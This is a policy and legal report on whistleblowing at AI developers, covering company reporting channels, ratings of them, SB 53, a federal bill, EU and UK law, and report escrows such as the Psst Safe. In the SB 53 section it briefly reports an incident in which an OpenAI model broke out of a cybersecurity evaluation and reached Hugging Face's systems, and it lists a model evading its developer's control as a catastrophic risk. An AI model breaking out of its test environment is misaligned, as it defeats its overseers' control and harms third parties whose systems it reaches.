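In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) proposed that a company's ethics board could act as a trusted contact point for whistleblowers. In their example, an engineer finds a severe safety flaw, but the research lead wants to release the model anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to the ethics board, which could take the matter to the board of directors, ideally to its risk committee. The ethics board could also advise the engineer to find a lawyer,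 or even to contact a government agency or the press.

Employees would find it easier to trust an ethics board that is independent of management than a department that answers to management. Because the board would belong to the company or work under contract to it, an engineer could also show it sensitive material with less worry about confidentiality. This matters when the information is itself dangerous, such as a method for getting a model to help with a biological weapon. Schuett and colleagues thought the arrangement would work only if staff knew about it and trusted the board, and if at least one member had experience with whistleblowing. They called the role very promising but warned that it "could easily make things worse".

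Their own examples of failed ethics boards support the warning. Google closed an external AI advisory council one week after announcing it. At Axon, which makes police equipment, nine of the eleven ethics board members resigned after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board. An employee who had confided in the board a month earlier would still have been working for Axon after most of the members who knew her identity had left.

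An order of recipients also needs deadlines. In the example of the failed test, the safety officer might have until 6 June to respond and the oversight body until 13 June, which would leave a week for a government body to act before the release. OpenAI sets no such deadlines for safety concerns. Whatever the timetable, an employee has good reason to skip some stages:

- She should skip the senior safety officer if that person made the decision she is questioning, seems likely to punish her, or cannot stop the harm in time. Anthropic's rule that reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer go to the president covers the first of these cases.
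- She should skip the oversight body if it has already approved the decision, if executives control what it hears, or if it will not meet until after the release.
- She should start with the government if a serious danger is imminent, if someone at the company might destroy evidence, or if her legal protection depends on it. AIWI points out that the Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial law, does not protect whistleblowers from retaliation if they report only inside their company and not to the SEC.

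Reporting to the government can also fail. According to OpenAI's EU appendix, European law may protect a person who goes public if the danger to the public is imminent, or if they reasonably believe that an authority would expose them to retaliation or that someone may conceal the evidence. OpenAI offers no equivalent protection to staff elsewhere.

### How outsiders rate these channels

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the shortfall by copying what others already do. The scores involve some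 subjective judgement and measure written commitments, so a company might do better or worse in practice.

The study faulted OpenAI's framework for not guaranteeing staff anonymity or protection from retaliation. OpenAI's separate Raising Concerns Policy addresses anonymity fairly well, since it offers an anonymous line and lists breaches of the Preparedness Framework among the concerns staff can raise. The line already existed when the study appeared, so the study identified a gap in the framework but did not show that OpenAI lacked an anonymous channel.

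OpenAI clearly forbids retaliation, but its policy has an exception for performance management, and there are doubts about whether the ban is enforceable. Protection is therefore far from guaranteed.

The 2026 AI Safety Index covers AI companies' whistleblowing policies. The Future of Life Institute rated each company from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, most of them drawn from an international standard, the EU's whistleblowing directive and business guidelines. It gave a zero wherever it found no information. Google and Meta earned much of their scores through their survey answers. xAI did not return the 2026 survey, so the Institute relied on its answers from the previous edition.

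| | Overall | Channels | Protection | Investigation | Oversight of the system | AI-specific rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Google | 5.6 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Meta | 4.7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At least one of OpenAI's scores looks wrong. The Institute gave it 0 for anonymous reporting with two-way contact, although OpenAI's policy describes such a system. A score of 10 there would raise OpenAI's overall score by about 0.3 and put it roughly level with Anthropic and Google. Other scores look too generous. OpenAI received full marks for acknowledging reports promptly and giving feedback within three months, but it promises this only for reports of misconduct. It also scored 10 for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, although AIWI found no such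 process in the policy. The small differences between the top three therefore mean very little, but the gap between them and xAI is too large for errors like these to explain.

A company can also have a good written policy and still treat critics poorly. The Institute called Meta's scores reasonable, but judged that Meta had undermined its policy by enforcing its non-disparagement agreement with Sarah Wynn-Williams. Meta scored 0 on whether it exempts safety reports from such agreements.

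AIWI's assessment of OpenAI is narrower and more detailed. AIWI reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy with specialists in whistleblowing and employment law and sent the company 13 recommendations. In a preliminary review, it judged that the 2026 version at least partly met eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. One of those three called for deadlines, which OpenAI has set only for misconduct reports. AIWI also found no way for staff to appeal an outcome, and no commitment to report on the channel's use to the board, employees or the public. Outside the EU appendix, OpenAI does not promise to ask for consent before sharing the identity of someone who makes a report.

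The review was part of AIWI's Publish Your Policies campaign, which began in July 2025 with more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees, legal experts and academics. The campaign's effect is hard to judge. Anthropic published its policy five months after the launch, and OpenAI expanded its own soon afterwards, but OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations.

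AIWI considers publishing the policy only a first step. It also wants companies to publish how many reports they receive, how many people stay anonymous, how often retaliation follows and whether the people who reported were satisfied. A rising share of anonymous reports, for example, might suggest that staff had become more afraid. Anthropic has committed to monitoring compliance with its RSP reporting policy and once shared some information about the channel's use in a review with METR. In the 2026 index, every company scored 0 for measuring how well its system works.

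### When the company investigates itself

The main objection to all these channels is that the company investigates itself. If the chief executive wants to release a model and an employee reports that it is unsafe, the people reviewing her report also work for the chief executive. Company lawyers have a duty to the company and need not pass her complaint to the government. AIWI says that OpenAI has not ruled out claiming attorney-client privilege, which could keep discussions of her report out of a later retaliation case. The US National Whistleblower Center, a non-profit, advises insiders to avoid internal channels in general, especially those that a legal department runs.

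AIWI cites two striking figures in support of this caution. About 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers had first reported internally, as had 95% of the people in the retaliation cases that the SEC documented. The second figure sounds alarming, but most retaliation would fall on internal reporters even if internal reporting were no riskier, simply because most people report internally. If 75% of all whistleblowers did so, the comparison would be:

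- internal reporters: 95 ÷ 75 ≈ 1.27 times the average rate of retaliation
- everyone else: 5 ÷ 25 = 0.20 times the average rate

Internal reporters would then face retaliation about six times as often. This is a rough estimate, because the two percentages describe different groups and neither comes from AI companies. Still, some difference is to be expected, since a company can hardly punish an employee for a report to the SEC that it never learns about. An anonymous internal line reduces the risk if the company really cannot identify the author.

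The first argument for internal channels is speed. If a model fails a safety test, a colleague with authority over the launch can postpone it the same afternoon, while a regulator would first have to work out what the test measured. The second argument is context. OpenAI tells staff that evaluating a safety concern "can be a high context endeavor", and this is often true. The test may have contained a bug, or another team may already have fixed the problem, and employees can find that out quickly. The third argument is secrecy, since a detailed report about a dangerous capability could help someone misuse it. But a government body can keep secrets too, so this is a much better argument against going to the press than against going to a regulator.

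These advantages are greatest when nobody senior knows about the problem. AIWI suggests that staff consider how likely that is before they report, and that they consult an independent lawyer before escalating anything serious. An engineer who has found a mistake that her managers would want to fix can probably use the internal channel with some confidence. The channel suits an engineer far less if her managers already know about the risk and have accepted it for commercial reasons. An outside hotline provider may hide her name, but the company still judges her report. OpenAI could easily improve its channel by letting staff appeal directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which now sees a safety concern only if Compliance decides to send it there.

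## Whistleblower laws in California, Washington and Europe

Even if a company has promised not to retaliate, an employee who loses her job for reporting a concern needs a right she can enforce in court. Whistleblower laws give her one if her report was a protected disclosure, meaning that the law forbids her employer to punish her for it. Whether it was protected depends on where she works, what her job is, what she reported and whom she told.

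Suppose an AI developer in San Francisco promises in an internal launch plan to test whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. A safety tester at the company learns that her managers skipped the test to meet the launch date. Skipping it broke the company's promise but no law, and it left her without a bad result to show anyone.

### California's general law

Most companies that develop the leading models are headquartered in California. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research group LawAI, calls section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code the most important existing protection for their staff.

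Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code protects employees in every industry who have reasonable cause to believe that they are disclosing a breach of a federal, state or local law or regulation. They are protected even if that belief turns out to be wrong. They can report to a government agency, to someone with authority over them, or to a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the breach. The section does not protect contractors, whom developers often hire to test models for dangerous behaviour.

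Ganz and Koch explain that a California law called SB 497 treats a dismissal or other punishment within 90 days of an employee's protected report as retaliation by default. The employer can rebut this, but the employee does not have to start by proving her managers' motives.

None of this helps the tester, because she has no breach to report. LawAI points out that even a test result showing that the model gave extremely effective help with a biological weapon would not give her one, unless releasing the model broke some law. State courts also forbid some dismissals that violate a clearly established public policy, but even a lawyer can struggle to predict which ones.

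The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. Test results can easily be trade secrets, so an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law may feel that she has to leave out the evidence that would make her report convincing.

### Whom and what SB 53 covers

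California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, closes part of this gap. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large one. The list has probably grown since, because newer models generally take more computing power.

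SB 53 protects reports of certain dangers even if no law has been broken, but only when they come from "covered employees", who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as a theft of the model that leads to injuries. LawAI expects this to include most staff whose work relates to safety. A court could read the definition more broadly, to include anyone who works on information security, or limit it to the few people who handle catastrophic risks. The tester very likely qualifies, but an engineer on the product team who heard the same news over lunch may not.

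Contractors do not qualify either. An earlier draft covered them, but an amendment removed them, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late changes had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that industry critics had sought.

A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The California Legislature defined this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

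- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

LawAI objects that no comparable state law sets a threshold of fifty casualties, and that employees can hardly calculate the exact harm from a risk nobody has seen before. A model that might kill hundreds of people one at a time would probably fall outside the definition, as would a huge cyberattack directed by a human.

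In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an employee who had foreseen a recent incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. To rely on SB 53's danger test, she would have needed reasonable cause to expect more than fifty casualties or a billion dollars of damage, but she had foreseen a break-in.

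The San Francisco tester has a different problem, because a biological weapon is plainly on the list but a skipped test is not itself evidence of danger. She has reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe if the company's previous model came close to the danger threshold the company set and the new one is much more capable. If earlier models were nowhere near that threshold, she may have only a careless decision to complain about.

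### When breaking a promise breaks the law

The tester's position is much stronger if the company also made its promise publicly. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, so a developer that skipped a test promised in its framework would break the law. Only the state's attorney general can seek the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation.

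Section 1102.5 would then protect any employee who reported the omission, including the product engineer, without anyone having to estimate casualties. The same applies if the company publishes a materially false account of how it followed the framework, such as one that lists the skipped test as completed.

So the tester's rights may depend on which document contained the promise. This is an odd basis for protecting people, and it gives companies a reason to promise less. If a framework commits a developer to run a named test, staff can report a failure to run it. They have much less to report if the framework only commits the developer to "appropriate evaluations".

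### Reporting and relief under SB 53

Under California's SB 53, a covered employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. She can also use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. The law does not protect her if she goes to the press. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress, since the statute does not define the term.

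SB 53 exempts her report from public records requests, but LawAI found no requirement that the attorney general accept anonymous reports or keep her identity confidential. If skipping the test broke no law, the attorney general also has no clear mandate to intervene, though the office may pass her report to other state agencies or the federal government. From January 2027, the office must publish anonymised yearly figures on the reports it has reviewed, which should at least show whether anyone uses the route.

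SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send the employee who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. Every quarter, it must share the disclosures and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. As written, these rules are better than OpenAI's own policy, which sets no deadlines for safety concerns. But the law does not require the company to finish its investigation by any date or to delay a release. If a tester reports a concern three weeks before a launch, the first update could arrive after the launch.

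Under SB 53, an employee may use the internal channel if she reports in good faith, but the ban on retaliation covers her only if she had reasonable cause for her belief. Someone with an honest worry but thin evidence could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under the law if the company retaliated. LawAI adds that the statute does not explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify who wrote an anonymous report. This is easier if only covered employees can use the channel, because fewer people could have written the report.

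Frontier developers may not make or enforce contracts that prevent protected reports. An exit agreement like the one OpenAI used until 2024 could no longer lawfully stop a covered employee from making such a report to the attorney general, but it could still restrict what she told a journalist.

If the company fires the tester, she has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor, though not necessarily the only or main one. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her lawyers.

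A whistleblower can immediately ask a court for a temporary injunction, which could keep her in her job while the case continues. She needs only reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred, and an appeal does not suspend the order. The judge must also consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. This is unusually relevant to early retaliation because it lets the court take account of colleagues who saw what happened to her and are deciding whether to speak. However, the injunction does not stop the company from dismissing her for unrelated conduct, so a plausible pretext could still succeed.

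LawAI puts the state's penalty for retaliation at up to $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer. Damages in the employee's own lawsuit are a more serious deterrent.

### The proposed federal law

Congress has passed separate whistleblower laws for industries such as railways and food processing, but no single federal statute covers the whole private sector. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, employees of publicly traded companies with AI products may be protected under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act if they disclose securities or shareholder fraud. A tester who reported a skipped test would have to show that skipping it was part of a deception of investors.

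The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would create a whistleblower law specifically for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it as S.1792 in May 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. MeriTalk named Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu as leaders of the House version, H.R.3460.

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, and sets no minimum for a company's revenue or computing power. It protects them if they reasonably believe that they are reporting one of the following:

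- a breach of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI
- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology

The danger test has no casualty threshold and no list of qualifying disasters. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used the words "substantial and specific" for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. The tester could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US attorney general, any member of Congress, her supervisor or a colleague with authority to act. She would still need some reason to think the untested model was dangerous, but she would not have to estimate how many people it might harm.

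Under the bill, an employee who faced retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could take the case to a jury in federal court. The bill allows several years for the court action. But the initial complaint follows the procedure in an aviation whistleblower law that normally gives employees only 90 days to file, so an employee who relied on the longer period could lose her claim.

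More helpfully, the aviation law also directs the department to investigate within 60 days and to order preliminary reinstatement if it finds reasonable cause. If Congress carried this over intact, the tester might be back at work in about two months, although such investigations often take much longer.

An employee who won would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not force her into arbitration first.

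### Criticism of the federal bill

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but propose many amendments. Their main objection to the danger test is the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. They argue that an employee would have to establish both a danger and an inadequate response, and that an employer could cite almost any response as a defence. LawAI had earlier viewed the same clause as filling the most important gap in existing law.

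The double burden is lighter than Gitau and colleagues suggest, because the bill requires only a reasonable belief that there has been such a failure. The phrase is most troublesome for the first person to raise a problem. When the tester tells her supervisor about the skipped test, senior management may not yet have had a chance to respond, so the company could argue that there was no failure for her to report. Deleting the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues recommend, would remove that argument with few drawbacks.

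They are also right about outside evaluators. Suppose the developer had asked an independent organisation to run the biological test, and a researcher there discovered that the developer had misreported the results. Because she works for the organisation, the bill on a plain reading gives her no claim against the developer. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone who gets access to a developer's non-public system under a written agreement with the developer. Even that might miss independent researchers who test public models without an agreement. Sayidali and colleagues point out that a company can suspend these researchers' accounts when they find something inconvenient.

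Lost equity is harder to assess. The bill promises double back pay but does not mention equity, and courts have disagreed about whether unvested equity counts. Take an engineer on the $557,000 that Ganz and Koch cite for Anthropic, about half of it in equity, who is out of work for a year:

- double back pay on her cash salary alone: 2 × $278,500 = $557,000
- double back pay on her total pay: 2 × $557,000 = $1,114,000

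The lower figure replaces a year's total pay but doesn't cover equity that would have vested in later years or risen in value, which for many staff is worth more. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to name equity explicitly in the back-pay clause, while Sayidali and colleagues would make clawing back equity a form of retaliation in itself.

Both groups would also like the bill to apply before anyone makes a report. Its ban on waivers helps only people who have already made one, whereas the SEC rule at issue in the 2024 complaint against OpenAI penalises the agreement itself. One case under that rule in the 2024 fiscal year led to an $18 million penalty.

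Gitau and colleagues also recommend California's 90-day presumption. Sayidali and colleagues describe the kind of dispute in which it would be useful. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said her concerns had nothing to do with the dismissal and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. If her objections counted as protected reports, such a presumption would require OpenAI to produce evidence for its reason.

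Gitau and colleagues also propose injunctions, temporary permission to stay for employees who would lose their visas, and protection for people who help a colleague to report. This last protection is important for collective voice. If the tester asked the product engineer to confirm that the test had not run, the bill might protect her report but not his help in preparing it. They would also fine companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for retaliation. A company with revenue of $5 billion could be fined $50 million, which is 5,000 times California's maximum penalty.

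### Progress in Congress and the threat to state laws

The bill went to the Senate committee on health, education and labour. Twenty-two groups had written to the committee's chairman in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office. In June 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons introduced nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still pending on 5 November.

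*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still pushing for new provisions on chip exports in the year-end defence bill. It is unclear whether the final text will include the whistleblower amendment. If Congress passes neither version by early January 2027, both lapse, and supporters will have to start again in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. Half of the whistleblower bill's original Senate sponsors were Democrats, so the change in control need not hurt its chances.

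A rival draft could replace parts of the state laws. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators. The draft includes its own whistleblower protections and would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

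Section 1102.5 should survive such an override because it applies to every industry. SB 53's whistleblower rules are more vulnerable because they apply only to companies that train very large models. But they are part of the state's Labor Code and deal with employment, so a court could rule either way.

The override could weaken section 1102.5 even without changing its wording. The section currently protects staff who report a developer for ignoring its published framework, because SB 53 makes that illegal. If Congress suspended SB 53's framework rules, staff would have no state violation to report. New federal duties could replace those rules, but staff would be protected only if a whistleblower law covered breaches of the new duties.

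President Trump has also tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that he ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state laws and to consider withholding funds from states that have them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 remains in force unless a court or Congress overrides it.

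### New York and Illinois

The tester would be better off in New York, where the state's general whistleblower law protects employees and many independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken a law. LawAI notes that significant harm to even one person can be enough. Employees normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before they go to a public body, with exceptions such as when the danger is imminent and serious.

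Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the exception among states, most of which protect only reports of illegality, but Illinois is also an exception. Its general law, which LawAI recommends as a model, covers any employee with a good-faith belief that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. Good faith is easier to show than reasonable cause, which would help a tester whose only evidence is a missing result.

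Both states have also been passing laws aimed at AI developers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) reports that Illinois legislators passed S.B. 315, the first state measure to require annual independent audits of the most advanced models. Whether or not these laws protect whistleblowers directly, they create duties for developers, and general whistleblower laws already protect employees who report breaches. For example, an Illinois employee who reported that her company had misled its auditor would probably not need to prove any danger to be protected.

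### The European Union

The EU adopted its Whistleblower Directive in 2019, and each member state must put it into national law. It protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, applies the Directive to breaches of the Act's rules from August 2026. Unlike New York's law, the Directive does not protect reports of lawful dangers in general, but it does protect reports of conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly breaking it.

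Suppose the tester worked in her company's Dublin office. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and assess and reduce the systemic risks they pose. Skipping the only serious test of whether a model can help with biological weapons could well breach that duty, whatever the company had promised. If the company had run other good tests for the same danger, skipping one might be lawful. The tester would need to reasonably believe that there was a breach, even if she later turned out to be mistaken.

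The Directive covers far more people than the American laws. Besides employees, it protects contractors, volunteers, shareholders, board members, job applicants, former staff and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. Many outside evaluators would therefore qualify. It also protects people who help a whistleblower to report, and colleagues who might suffer for their connection to the whistleblower, so the product engineer who confirmed that the test had not run would have his own claim.

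The Directive is a good example of staged escalation:

1. It encourages people to report internally first, if the company can deal with the breach effectively and they do not fear retaliation.
2. They may go to an official authority at any time, with or without an internal report.
3. They may go public if an authority has failed to take appropriate action in time. They may do so sooner if they reasonably believe that the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or that an authority would expose them to retaliation or is unlikely to deal with the breach.

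Unlike the Right to Warn letter, the Directive sets deadlines. As Ganz and Koch note, it requires an acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months. An authority can take six months in justified cases. If the tester reported on 1 June and the authority acknowledged her report on 8 June, she might have to wait until 8 September before going public. To go public before a launch on 20 June, she would have to rely on the exception for imminent danger, and she might struggle to show such danger without a test result.

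The official recipient could be a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office opened an online tool in November 2025 that lets people send reports, receive updates and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. Gitau and colleagues call it the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI, though two of them advised on it. Someone in San Francisco could also use the tool, but the Directive works through the employment laws of member states and would probably not protect her from her American employer.

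If the Dublin tester lost her job, she would have to show that she had made a report and then suffered a detriment. The court would presume that the two were connected, and the company would have to justify its decision. California's rule is harder for an employee to meet because she must first show that the report contributed to her dismissal. The Directive also requires access to interim relief, which national laws provide in different ways. In Ireland, an employee can normally apply to a court for this relief within 21 days of dismissal.

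### The United Kingdom

British law has protected whistleblowers since the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added the relevant rules to the Employment Rights Act 1996. A worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger, including that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". The danger need not be unlawful, so a tester at Google DeepMind in London might have a claim that her counterpart under California's section 1102.5 would not.

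Under the British law, the probability of harm matters but the number of possible victims does not. Tribunals have read "likely" in this law to mean more probable than not. Suppose the tester believes the untested model has a 2% chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people. In California she could argue that this is a foreseeable and material risk. In Britain the company would reply that harm is unlikely. She could answer that even a 2% chance of mass death already puts people in danger, but a tribunal might not agree.

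A worker in the UK qualifies for protection most easily if she tells her employer or seeks advice from a lawyer. She can also go to a "prescribed person", a regulator or other official whom the government has listed for a particular subject. She must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and falls within that person's remit. The list includes members of parliament and the Health and Safety Executive, but the UK has no dedicated regulator for AI models. The conditions for going to the press are stricter. She must not act for personal gain, and going public must be reasonable in the circumstances. Normally she must also have reported the matter already, or reasonably fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. Parliament relaxed some of these conditions for exceptionally serious failures.

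Confidentiality agreements cannot prevent a protected disclosure. An employee dismissed for making one can claim uncapped compensation, however short her service. She can also ask a tribunal for interim relief if she applies within seven days of the dismissal. If the tribunal thinks she is likely to win, it can order the company to reinstate her or to keep paying her until the final hearing. Seven days is very little time to find a lawyer and assemble evidence, so a tester who is thinking about reporting should prepare beforehand.

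### The skipped test under each law

The table assumes that the tester works in the place concerned, that the company promised the test only in an internal plan, and that it fires her for reporting. "Relief" means getting her job or pay back, at least temporarily. None of these whistleblower rules would let her postpone the launch herself.

| Law | Would it protect her? | Whom she could tell | How soon relief could come |
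|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | No, unless she reasonably suspects a breach of law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues with authority to act | If protected, a temporary injunction as soon as a court hears her request |
| California, SB 53 | Yes, if her job covers such risks and she has reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, certain covered colleagues | A temporary injunction as soon as a court hears her request |
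| Federal bill (not yet law) | Yes, if she reasonably believes that the company failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, colleagues with authority to act | Perhaps 60 days for preliminary reinstatement; access to a court after 180 days |
| New York | Yes, if she reasonably believes that there is a substantial and specific danger | Her employer, then public bodies | When a court grants an injunction; no fixed deadline |
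| Illinois | Yes, if she believes in good faith that there is such a danger | Government agencies and her employer | When a court orders it; no fixed deadline |
| EU Directive | Yes, if she reasonably believes that skipping the test breached the AI Act or defeated its purpose | Her employer, national authorities, the AI Office; the public in some cases | Depends on the country; in Ireland she normally has 21 days to apply for interim relief |
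| United Kingdom | Yes, if she reasonably believes that someone is likely to be in danger | Her employer, a lawyer, prescribed persons; the press under strict conditions | At an early tribunal hearing, if she applies within seven days |

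## The Psst Safe, which holds a report until a colleague reports the same thing

Whistleblower laws mostly help an employee after her company has punished her. An information escrow is meant to spare her from speaking alone. It holds a report, unread or unused, until a condition agreed in advance is met, usually the arrival of a second report about the same matter. In January 2025, a small non-profit called Psst opened the Psst Safe, an information escrow for technology and government workers.

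### The original proposal

Legal scholars first designed such a service for victims of sexual harassment. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposed letting a victim leave a complaint with an independent agent, who would forward it to the authorities only after receiving another complaint against the same person.

The escrow deals with the first-mover problem by hiding the order of the reports. A depositor doesn't know whether hers is the first report or the one that completes a match, and the agent releases them all together. The reports are also more credible, because it is hard to accuse two people of copying when they describe the same conduct and neither could have seen the other's account. Many AI staff are unsure whether they have seen any wrongdoing, and a match can reassure them.

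Ayres and Unkovic tested the idea with a simple simulation of professors who each harass up to four students. They assumed 10% of victims would complain directly, and 20% of the rest would join in once someone had complained. They then added an escrow that released complaints in pairs, and assumed it would attract 15% of the silent victims and 5% of those who would have complained directly. The average chance that a harassing professor would face an investigation rose from 27.3% to 31.2%, although nearly three-quarters of the deposits were never matched.

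That modest gain disappeared under other assumptions. When the escrow needed three complaints instead of two, 97.1% of deposits stayed unmatched and investigations became 2.7% less likely than with no escrow. Investigations also became slightly less likely when 70% of victims were willing to complain directly, because the escrow mostly diverted complaints that the authorities would otherwise have received. The inputs were informal guesses by professors and students, so the exact percentages mean little. But the simulation shows that an escrow can do harm, and that it works best when few people would speak alone and several know about the same wrongdoing.

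### Results from Callisto

Callisto, an American non-profit, built an escrow for students who had survived sexual assault. In its first version, Callisto Campus, a student could ask Callisto to hold her report and send it to her college only if another student named the same perpetrator. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) reported that 13 universities with more than 100,000 students had adopted it. Survivors who visited their university's Callisto site were five times as likely to report the assault as those who did not (six times, according to Callisto's *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault*), and the average delay before reporting fell from 11 months to four.

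These figures are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about the effect of matching, because survivors who look up a reporting website are probably already more inclined to report, and the site also let students send a report straight to the college.

The current version, Callisto Vault, sends nothing to the college. Survivors enter an identifier for the perpetrator, and if two enter the same one, a counsellor reviews the match and contacts each of them separately. Callisto says that 15% of the entries in a two-year pilot led to a match. A blog post by the law firm DLaw Group, *Callisto*, gives a much lower figure of about one in 40 survivors. The two figures measure different things and may cover different periods, but both suggest that most survivors who made an entry had not been matched.

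Reports from an AI company's staff would also be harder to match. Two engineers worried about the same skipped test may describe it quite differently, whereas two students who accuse the same man can both identify him.

### Following a deposit through the Safe

Jennifer Gibson, a whistleblower lawyer, founded Psst with two colleagues after seeing what happened when insiders came forward separately. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Whisper Networking* (2025), she described three people at Meta who each knew part of a story about how the company moderated posts on the war in Gaza. Each took their part to a different journalist or campaign group, and the story never came out.

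Suppose that the safety tester from the previous section, whose managers skipped a test for biological weapons risk, decides to use the Safe. She should do so from a personal device with no work software on it, and away from the company's network. The site asks her to choose what Psst should do with her deposit:

- send it to the legal team immediately, so that she can get advice
- keep it encrypted unless it matches another deposit, and then put her in touch with a lawyer
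- store it privately with a date stamp, in case she wants to use it later

She selects her industry, employer and subject from drop-down menus and describes what she knows, even if it is only part of the story. She can withhold her name, but Psst's lawyers need some way to reach her, such as a new encrypted email address that does not identify her.

Her browser encrypts the account before sending it, so someone who broke into the database could not read it. But Psst's lawyers hold the key and could open her deposit at any time. Until there is a match, she has only their promise that they will not. The company name and area of work stay unencrypted so that the legal team can look for matches.

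If a colleague makes a deposit about the same company and area of work, the lawyers can see that the labels match. According to Psst, they decrypt the matched entries only if the depositors had asked for advice in the event of a match. They contact the two people separately, without telling either who the other is. The tester and her colleague can later meet and act together, but only if both consent.

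Ayres and Unkovic preferred a stricter rule, under which the agent would forward matched complaints automatically. Depositors could not back out, but each would know that the other couldn't either. Psst's rule is better for someone who has second thoughts, but the tester could get a match and still end up alone if her colleague decides to do nothing.

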